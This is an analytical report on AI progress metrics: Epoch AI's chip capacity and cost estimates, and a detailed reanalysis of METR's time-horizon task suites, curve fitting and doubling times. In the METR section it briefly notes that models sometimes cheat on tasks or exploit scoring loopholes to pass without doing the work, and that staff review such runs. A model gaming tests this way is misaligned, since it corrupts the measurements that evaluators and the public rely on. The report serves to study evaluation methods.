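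Epoch describes the later figure as growth in total available capacity, but fitted it to the capacity sold in each quarter. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* defines by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch publishes the quarterly figures behind both estimates, so anyone can refit the trend and change one thing at a time:

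| Data in the fit | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's installed stock, 2019 to 2024 (Epoch's fit) | 2.3 |
| The same stock, from the second quarter of 2022 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia's quarterly sales in the same quarters | 3.6 |
| Nvidia's quarterly sales, extended to the third quarter of 2025 | 3.3 |
| Sales of all five makers, same quarters | 3.9 |
| The same, plus the incomplete last quarter of 2025 | 3.4 |
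| All five makers (Epoch's fit) | 3.3 |

Switching from stock to sales changes the growth rate the most. When the H100 arrived, Nvidia's quarterly sales rose 5.8-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023. Those chips were added to a stock that had built up over years, which rose only 1.7-fold in the older table. Some of that gap comes from the two tables' different methods. Adding the newer sales figures to the older stock would give growth of about 2.3-fold for 2023. The older table counts 16-bit operations rather than 8-bit ones, but this hardly matters here because an A100, the H100's predecessor, has about 32% of an H100's speed at either precision.

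Adding the other makers raises the rate from 3.3 to 3.9, and more than half of that increase comes from AMD, Amazon and Huawei, whose figures begin in 2024. These three accounted for a quarter of the capacity sold in the first three months of 2024, and the fit counts their earlier sales as zero. Epoch thinks the missing years have little effect on the growth rate because these makers accounted for less than 10% of production at that point. That is true of cumulative capacity sold up to then, but the trend line is fitted to quarterly sales, which their sudden appearance affects much more.

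When the fit starts in the first quarter of 2024, so that the data cover all five makers throughout, sales grow by a factor of 2.7 a year, both for Nvidia alone and for all five together. Nvidia's share was 62% at the start and 61% at the end. Leaving out the other makers therefore lowers the total but hardly affects the growth rate.

The figures for the final quarter of 2025 include only about a month of Nvidia's sales, and including that quarter lowers the rate from 3.9 to 3.4. This may be why Epoch's own figure is 3.3.

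### Quarterly sales and the installed stock

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. The earlier figure of 3.3 was an average over both periods. Epoch saw signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

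Growth has also been uneven in recent quarters. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, credit part of the growth to Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips and doubled the computing power of its shipments in one quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of TPUs shipped rose by only about 65%, and a shift to more powerful chips accounted for the rest of the increase in computing power.

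The installed stock can grow faster or slower than sales. It lagged behind during the surge of 2023 and then overtook them. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled while the year's new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Ignoring retired chips, these two figures imply that 74% of the stock at the end of 2024 had been installed that same year:

stock at end of 2024 + 2.7 × additions in 2024 = 3 × stock at end of 2024

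additions in 2024 = 2/2.7 × stock at end of 2024

If additions then grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock grows 2.7-fold. When additions grow at a constant rate, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches that rate. The slowdown after 2023 would therefore produce a tripling of the stock in 2025 followed by a smaller multiple in 2026, even if sales growth has been steady since.

Another measure of growth is the computing power of the largest single data center. Epoch AI found that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Companies can raise this figure faster than the world's total computing power by concentrating more of their chips at one site.

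### Capacity to run AI agents

An AI agent works through a long task by calling a model many times, usually with a growing record of its work so far. Running a trained model is called inference, and two chips with the same peak speed can differ greatly in how many agents they can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index to capture this difference by accounting for arithmetic speed, memory, and communication between chips.

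The choice of unit makes a large difference to the growth rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the agent-running capacity of all AI chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold. The capacity index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier context, already stored in memory, and about 1,000 new tokens to process.

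Memory affects the result in two ways. The stored context takes up space, so a chip with more memory can hold more requests. The chip must also reread that context to generate each new token, and for long contexts this often takes longer than the arithmetic.

A number stored in 4 bits takes up half as much memory as one stored in 8 bits and moves in half the time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers, typically at twice the 8-bit speed or more. The previous generation, Hopper, could not. A count of 8-bit operations leaves out this advantage. On Li's index, a Blackwell GB300 has eight times the capacity of a Hopper H200. In Epoch's sales table, the same generation of Blackwell chip counts as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the H200 counts as one.

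By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the world's capacity to run agents but only 50% of its peak 8-bit speed. Per unit of peak 8-bit speed, they therefore provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as other chips on average.

The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold rise is 4.2 to 5.1, which covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold but not the choice of workload. With much shorter contexts, memory would matter less, and growth would probably be closer to 2.6-fold.

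The interval also doesn't cover errors in the index itself. When Epoch tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a GB300, actual throughput was about half of what the index predicted. The same percentage shortfall on every chip would leave the growth rate unchanged, but older chips may come closer to their predicted performance because programmers have had longer to write efficient software for them. Epoch's sales table suggests that Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, already provided about half of all agent capacity in mid-2025. If only Blackwell chips fall short by half, the true growth would be roughly 4-fold, just below the published interval.

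People may be tempted to compare the 4.6-fold rise with the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly sales, but those figures differ both in unit and in whether they describe stock or sales. All four combinations are available:

| | Peak 8-bit speed | Capacity to run agents |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold to date, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Chips sold per quarter | 2.5 a year since 2024 | 3.3 from second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 |

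Stock and sales are growing at almost the same rate when measured by peak speed, but sales are growing more slowly than the stock when measured by agent capacity. The stock's growth in agent capacity therefore has to slow unless sales growth speeds up again. If the next year's sales add 3.3 times as much agent capacity as the last year's, the stock will grow 3.6-fold. Epoch also expects a slowdown, partly because the step from Hopper to Blackwell was unusually large. It estimates that the next step, from the GB300 to Rubin, will increase agent capacity per chip about 2.2-fold.

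### The cost of a fixed score

Users of AI may care more about what a given level of ability costs. In *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman found the cheapest model that could reach each benchmark score at each point in time. They counted the full cost of answering a question, accounting for how many tokens the model used. This matters because a model with half the price per token costs just as much to use if it writes twice as many tokens.

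The 13-fold rate is an average over five benchmarks and many score levels. It corresponds to a fall of 47% a quarter, and the quarterly rates for subsets of the data convert to very different yearly multiples:

| Costs included | Fall per quarter | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five benchmarks | 47% | 13 |
| Games and puzzles | 39–43% | 7–9 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 |
| Scores that a model has just reached for the first time | 66% | 75 |
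| Scores first reached two years earlier | 32% | 5 |

The yearly multiple varies by a factor of two or three depending on the benchmark, and by a factor of 16 depending on how long ago a model first reached the score. On average, prices fall more slowly as that time increases, but this slowdown appeared in only three of the five benchmarks. One possible reason, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall reflects shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computing.

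Their best-known example is one of the fast cases. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, a score of 75% cost about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. The score is scaled so that guessing earns 0% and a perfect paper 100%, so with four options per question, 75% means 81.25% correct answers. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives only the 81.25% figure.

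Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The new average is near the bottom of that range but doesn't contradict it, since averaging over many scores removes most of the extremes. Short periods also produce extreme yearly rates. A 30-fold price cut within six months converts to 900-fold a year, even if prices don't keep falling at that pace.

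Someone budgeting for a newly reached level of ability would underestimate the fall in cost by using only the average rate. At 13-fold a year, the cost falls about 160-fold in two years, but if the quarterly fall starts at 66% and eases steadily to 32%, the cost falls about 350-fold. For an ability that models have had for two years, the average would overstate how fast the cost will keep falling.

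Emberson and Roodman warn against treating their numbers as exact, because they have only three years of data and there are several reasonable ways to average it. Companies may also train models specifically for well-known benchmarks, which would lower the price of a given score more than the price of useful work. And few customers switch to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears. Frontier training costs, by contrast, are rising. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch estimate that training a frontier language model has become about 3.5 times more expensive each year since 2020.

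### Training efficiency and the scale of comparison

Better training methods are one reason a fixed score gets cheaper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023.

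Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace those gains to particular inventions. They took Ho and colleagues' result to imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. By training small models with and without the period's main innovations, they could account for less than a 10-fold gain. They estimated from other papers that the innovations they had not tested contributed less than another 10-fold. The combined gain was under 100-fold, which over 11 years means a halving time of at least 20 months.

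They found most of the missing gain by repeating the comparison at different scales. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, improves faster with additional compute than the LSTM, the older design that it replaced. To see why this matters, suppose that a model's error falls as a power of its training compute C:

error of old design = a × C^(−α)

error of new design = b × C^(−β)

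The efficiency gain is the factor by which the old design needs more compute to match the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same for small and large models. If β is larger, the gain rises with C, so how much more efficient the new design is depends on the scale. For example, if the gain is 2-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it is 256-fold at 10²³ FLOP.

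When they included scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to Transformers. That gain corresponds to a halving time of about 10 months, well inside Ho and colleagues' interval. The 6,930-fold figure is partly extrapolated from experiments far smaller than frontier training runs, so it is less certain than the small-scale results. Researchers who train small models have probably seen much slower progress than the headline rate.

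Scale dependence also means that measured efficiency can keep rising without new inventions. In the example, if frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, the gain from the same design change grows 1.6-fold a year. Analysts often multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency to get growth in "effective compute", and treat the two as independent. If part of the efficiency growth comes from compute growth, slower compute growth would also slow efficiency growth.

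## Repeated tests: METR's change of task suite

The most widely quoted growth rate for AI capabilities is the doubling time of METR's time horizon. In January 2026 METR changed the tasks used to calculate it and measured some of the same models again, so the results show how much the growth rate depends on the tasks. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

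### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon refers to how long people need to do a task, not how long a model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

METR first measures how long people take to complete its tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and pays them bonuses for success and speed. Nguyen and Fithian note that each task typically gets about four attempts. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

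Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks seem shorter than they are. The bias is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. Only recent models can do many of those tasks, so Kwa and colleagues think they may be underestimating the pace of improvement.

Next, each model attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. The model works inside a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure, using a pass mark based on human performance for tasks with a continuous score. Staff review suspicious runs for cheating.

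Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. In the fit, each task from a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that large families don't dominate.

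For example, a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6 has a 65% chance on a half-hour task, 35% on a two-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is the value of t that satisfies

0.6 × (log₂ 60 − log₂ t) = ln 4

which gives about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. If β were the same for every model, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two would double at the same rate.

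The curve describes an average over tasks, so a model need not have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon at the time, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating runs therefore adds much less information than adding tasks, and a horizon depends heavily on which tasks of each length are in the suite.

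### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

The original suite, version 1.0, had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR removed 15 of these, revised 53 others and added 73 new ones, for a total of 228. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

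The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made estimates for the strongest models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old suite. The other task lengths are estimates, and errors in them mostly affect the newest models.

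METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had a version 1.0 horizon. Some of the others were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR published both values for seven models:

| Model | Released | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
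| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

(These values predate a statistical correction that METR made in March 2026.)

The time horizon grew 34-fold from GPT-4 1106 to Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks and 89-fold on the new ones. Most of that difference comes from GPT-4 1106, whose horizon is about five minutes shorter on the new tasks.

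GPT-4's horizon is unusually hard to estimate precisely. The original suite combined very short tasks, mostly under 15 seconds, with tasks that mostly take people more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues say this gap limits how well they can measure horizons in between. Nguyen and Fithian later found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. All four GPT-4 values in the table lie in or near these two ranges. If four-minute and eight-minute tasks are about equally hard for a model, a small change in its success rate can greatly change its estimated horizon.

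METR published these doubling times for the two versions, with 95% intervals for two of the three periods:

| Models in the fit | Version 1.0 (days) | Version 1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5, using old values for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

### Different models, new software or new tasks

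The two versions cover different sets of models, but this doesn't explain why the trend changed. A least-squares refit to the seven models in the first table, using their public release dates, gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old values and 138 days with the new ones. Both are about 5% longer than METR's figures for the period since 2023, but the slope rises by 26% in both the refit and METR's estimates.

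About three quarters of the increase in slope comes from the two versions of GPT-4. Changing only their values shortens the doubling time from 174 days to 146, while changing only the values of the five models from 2025 shortens it to 163. Fitted alone, those five models have nearly the same doubling time on both suites, 122 days and 118. Five models released within nine months are weak evidence about a trend, but they suggest that the new tasks hardly changed the measured pace during 2025. The new tasks mainly changed the estimate of how far models had come since GPT-4.

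This weakness was already known. When Kwa and colleagues first fitted a trend to 2023 and 2024, they had only the same two GPT-4 versions for 2023, and their error bars were very wide. They created the set of very short tasks so they could add GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend.

The doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89, although that period includes neither version of GPT-4 in the table. Lower values for other early models are a likely reason. For example, the value for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, dropped from 9.2 minutes to about 5.

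To check the effect of the new software, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of them on the new tasks with both. It concluded that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly differently on the old tasks, both doing better with Vivaria. Three models have results for all four combinations, and a line fitted to each row gives the doubling time in the last column:

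| Tasks and software | GPT-4o (minutes) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (minutes) | o3 (minutes) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 | 56 | 94 | 104 |
| Old tasks, Inspect | 6.0 | 59 | 78 | 90 |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 6 | 56 | 116 | 82 |
| New tasks, Inspect | 5 | 57 | 119 | 76 |

Changing the tasks affected the trend more than changing the software did, whichever software METR used. Still, the software seems to affect the growth rate more than it affects most individual horizons. On the old tasks, the doubling time across all five models is 122 days with Vivaria and 105 with Inspect, mostly because GPT-4o, the oldest model, has a horizon a third shorter with Inspect. These doubling times are rough because the three models in the table span only 11 months and METR rounded the new-task horizons to whole minutes. The rounding alone makes the last two doubling times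 uncertain by about three days each.

GPT-4 0314's horizon fell by 35% on the new tasks. METR ran that test with the old software before OpenAI withdrew the model, so the new software can't have caused the drop. GPT-4 1106's horizon fell by 57%, and both the new tasks and the new software may have contributed.

The unmeasured lengths of the long tasks are another possible source of error. If they inflated the new horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 25%, correcting this would lengthen the seven-model doubling time only from 138 days to 143. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) similarly found that uncertainty in human times changed doubling times by less than 10% in every variation tried. It could not test whether METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are.

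### Why the doubling time since 2019 did not change

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. To fit a trend from 2019 onwards, it used version 1.0 values for those three models and version 1.1 values for the later ones.

Adding GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the fit greatly reduces the effect of the new GPT-4 values. In the seven-model fit, the average release date is in late November 2024. The two versions of GPT-4 came out 625 and 388 days earlier, so lowering their horizons makes the line much steeper. With the three early models included, the average date moves back to August 2023. The earlier version of GPT-4 is then 150 days before the average and the later one 87 days after it, and the effects of their lower horizons on the slope nearly cancel.

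The longer period also makes the slope less sensitive to any single model, because the sum of squared distances from the average date is more than eight times as large. Calculating how the new values change the slope requires the early models' dates but not their horizons. For the ten models together, the new values make the slope about 3% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 196 days to about 190. METR's figure did not fall, probably because its old and new fits also include different models.

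Reusing the old values for the earliest models seems reasonable. All 73 added tasks come from HCAST, a collection of mostly longer tasks, and GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 passed at most 1% of HCAST tasks in the original study. Adding tasks they would nearly always fail probably wouldn't change their horizons much. The two versions of GPT-4 had passed 23% and 30%, so a harder selection of tasks could lower their horizons more.

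The splice makes growth look slower between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and faster afterwards, and METR reports that a straight line fits the spliced series slightly less well. The estimated growth since 2023 can therefore change substantially even if the average since 2019 does not.

### Three percentages for the same change

The change from 165.3 days to 130.8 can sound small or large depending on how people express it:

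| Measure | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time (days) | 165.3 | 130.8 | 21% shorter |
| Doublings per year | 2.21 | 2.79 | 26% more |
| Yearly multiple | 4.6 | 6.9 | 50% larger |

METR wrote that progress was 20% more rapid on the new tasks, but 20% is the reduction in doubling time. Progress was 26% faster when measured by the number of doublings in a given time, which is what speed usually means.

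The yearly multiple exaggerates the change more when growth is faster. For the period since 2024, the doubling time fell by only 19%, less than for the period since 2023, but the yearly multiple rose by 70%, from 10.2 to 17.4. Comparing doublings per year avoids this problem because that number is proportional to the slope of the fitted line.

Some accounts have also confused the effect of new tasks with the effect of a shorter time window. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* contrasts METR's original seven-month doubling time with a new one of about 3.5 months (roughly 10 times growth per year), and presents the update as confirmation that progress had sped up. But the old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days, or about 3.6 months, for models since 2024. The drop from METR's figure of 196 days since 2019 to 89 days since 2024 reflects changes in both the window and the tasks. The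 window accounts for about two thirds of the increase in doublings per year, and the tasks account for about a third.

The post gives the new trends' doubling times as four months for 2024 to 2025 and three months for 2025 alone, but those numbers match METR's for models since 2023 and since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) makes a similar mistake by attributing a four-month doubling time to the original plot. METR's original figure was seven months, and four months is close to the version 1.1 figure for the years since 2023.

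### Whether the shift could be chance

The new doubling time of 131 days is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR warned, this is weak evidence that the two estimates agree, because the suites share many tasks and the errors from those tasks largely cancel in the difference between the estimates.

The standard error of a difference takes this into account:

SE of difference = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

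Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two slopes, and r is the correlation between the slopes. METR's intervals convert to standard errors of about 0.28 and 0.29 doublings a year, and the slopes differ by 0.58. If the suites had no tasks in common, r would be zero and the difference would be 1.4 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance.

METR did not publish the correlation, but the task counts give a rough estimate. For two averages based on n₁ and n₂ equally important, independent tasks, with m in common, the correlation r is m/√(n₁ × n₂). The two suites have 155 tasks in common, which gives r = 0.79. Counting only the 102 that METR left unrevised gives r = 0.52. At these correlations, the difference is between 2.1 and 3.1 standard errors.

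This check is only approximate, because time horizons are not simple averages, tasks within a family are related, and the two fits cover different models. But it suggests that the difference is too large to dismiss just because the intervals overlap. METR could settle the matter by repeatedly resampling both suites together, drawing the same shared tasks for each, and recording the difference between the two slopes each time.

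METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. If so, more data would not make the two doubling times converge, because they describe growth on somewhat different kinds of work. METR considers the new suite better overall, and the repaired scoring and additional long tasks are good reasons to prefer it. But only part of the change from 165 days to 131 corrects errors, and nobody has published a fit that separates the effect of repairing tasks from the effect of adding them. Refitting the trend with just the 155 shared tasks, first in their old form and then in their new one, would separate the two.

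METR soon needed harder tasks again. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of its tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Joining the new results to the old series will require models that METR has measured on both sets of tasks, preferably including some as old as GPT-4.

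## Reanalysis of the same tests: corrections to METR's time horizons

During 2026, METR and several outside analysts reexamined existing test results without rerunning the models. They questioned the fitted curve, the human completion times, and the scoring of runs in which a model cheated. Many of their corrections matter most for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a published time horizon of 12 hours, but reasonable alternative analyses put it between about 5 and 12 hours. Changing that one horizon moves the doubling time since 2023 by only about 5%. An error that grows steadily with task length would distort the growth rate more, and the human completion times may contain such an error.

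### The regularization error

METR chooses h and β for each model by maximizing the log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve gives high probabilities to the outcomes that actually occurred. Until 3 March 2026, its software also subtracted a penalty for steep curves:

quantity to maximize = 10 × log-likelihood − β²

Statisticians use penalties like this, called regularization, to keep flexible models from fitting noise. Here there was no good reason to pull β toward zero, and doing so made every curve slightly too flat. METR's code now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty no longer has a practical effect.

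Flattening a curve moves the 50% point away from the task lengths where most of the data lie. Suppose the results firmly establish that a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate then falls to 50% at 9.9 hours if β = 0.6, and at 13.7 hours if β = 0.5. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of two-hour tasks, the same flattening lowers the horizon from 24 minutes to 18.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry writes that in the real estimates, the penalty had lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, with little effect in between. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

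The error made the trend too steep at both ends, so fixing it should lengthen the doubling time. Metavert read METR's data file in October 2026 and found a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Shortly before the fix, METR's chart showed about 123 days, according to Aigazine. That is a difference of about 5% fewer doublings a year after the fix. Some of the difference may come from models METR has added since, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 17.4 hours.

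### Easy tasks and the shape of the curve

Barry then looked for other modeling choices that affect the results. He used Opus 4.6 as his main example because it was closest to the upper end of the task suite, where little data constrains the curve.

Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not actually done. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

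The cause is a handful of failures on easy tasks. Opus 4.6's published horizons, 12.0 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, imply a β of about 0.41, at which the model should fail about one in 50 one-minute tasks. The altered data imply a steeper curve, with a β of about 0.66, at which it should fail only about one in 400. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a curve that gives a very low probability to something that happened, so a few careless failures on short tasks can keep the fitted curve flat. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end, so the flat curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Among the models Barry checked, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in this test.

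Barry tried several other methods that are less sensitive to careless failures: limiting the maximum success rate to 99.5%, using curves that approach 100% more slowly, minimizing squared errors instead of maximizing likelihood, and taking a rolling average of success rates instead of fitting a formula. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon from a reasonable method was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Across recent models, the alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

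Barry compared the curves by cross-validation. For each model, he left out one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results he had left out. A logistic curve with the same slope (β) for every model gave the most accurate predictions. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. With the shared slope, Barry's figures imply a horizon of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6.

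*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, an independent refit, compares METR's logistic curve with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never becomes more likely as tasks get longer. Switching to isotonic regression raises the doubling time from 121 days to 130 at 50% success and lowers it from 121 days to 111 at 80%. These opposite shifts would be expected if the logistic curve is too flat for the strongest models.

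Reanalyses differ more on the level of the 80% horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that these horizons are about ten times too long because METR does not model how tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The article treats the error as a level shift that moves forecasts by no more than about a year. Barry's alternatives, by contrast, mostly make the horizons longer.

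### Results without the public tasks

Instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are publicly available, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. When Barry left these tasks out, most 50% horizons changed by less than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning research tasks. The suite includes five of these tasks, all public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of its runs on one of those four tasks and in all of its runs on the other three.

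There is little sign that training on the solutions caused this jump, though it could have. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and simple checks found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The model also does well on other tasks that involve optimizing a program or a model. Barry suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter, and he considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of the modeling decisions. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which accounts for that choice, runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

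### Noise in the human completion times

Barry used tasks that several people had completed to estimate that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The factor is about four for lengths that METR's staff had estimated.

Because of random errors of this kind, the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times came out too high. A model that passes them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. As a simple check, Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

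He also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds further random noise to the task lengths, refits the horizons, and measures how much they change. The analyst then extends that relationship backwards to estimate what the horizon would be without noise:

horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(kλ)

noise-free horizon = observed horizon × e^(−k)

Here λ is the amount of added noise relative to the noise already present, and k comes from fitting the first equation to the simulations. Setting λ to −1 removes all the existing noise and gives the second equation. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise raised the horizon by about 57% on average, so removing it lowers the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%.

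This adjustment is very uncertain. In individual simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain had effects ranging from none to a 150% increase. Barry estimates an overall reduction of 25 to 40% for Opus 4.6, but he could not rule out reductions anywhere from 0 to 60% for frontier models.

The noise adjustment also overlaps with the choice of curve, so adding up the separate percentage cuts would exaggerate the total reduction. With a shared slope, the adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by only another 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. After the adjustment, the four curves for which SIMEX worked gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Removing the public tasks as well lowered these estimates to a little over 5 hours.

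### What these corrections do to the doubling time

Barry did not publish doubling times for his alternatives, but they are easy to calculate if only the horizon for Opus 4.6 changes. The fit below covers the seven models whose horizons METR published for both versions of the suite, plus GPT-5.2 at 5.9 hours and Opus 4.6. With current values for the three newest models and January 2026 values for the rest, the doubling time is 133 days, close to METR's 129.

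| Estimate used for Opus 4.6 | Horizon (hours) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the regularization fix | 14.5 | 132 |
| METR's current estimate | 12.0 | 133 |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours (15% cut) | 10.2 | 135 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9.0 | 136 |
| Shared slope | 8.4 | 137 |
| Noise adjustment | 7.6 | 137 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 | 138 |
| Private tasks only, with noise adjustment | 5.3 | 141 |

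Even the largest cut, which more than halves the horizon, adds only about a week to the doubling time. Horizons grew roughly 200-fold over the almost three years the models span, so a factor-of-two error in the last model's horizon makes little difference.

A bias that several recent models share has a larger effect on the doubling time. Barry found that noise in the task lengths had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If correcting for this noise cut the horizons of Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 by 36% each, the doubling time would rise from 133 days to 144.

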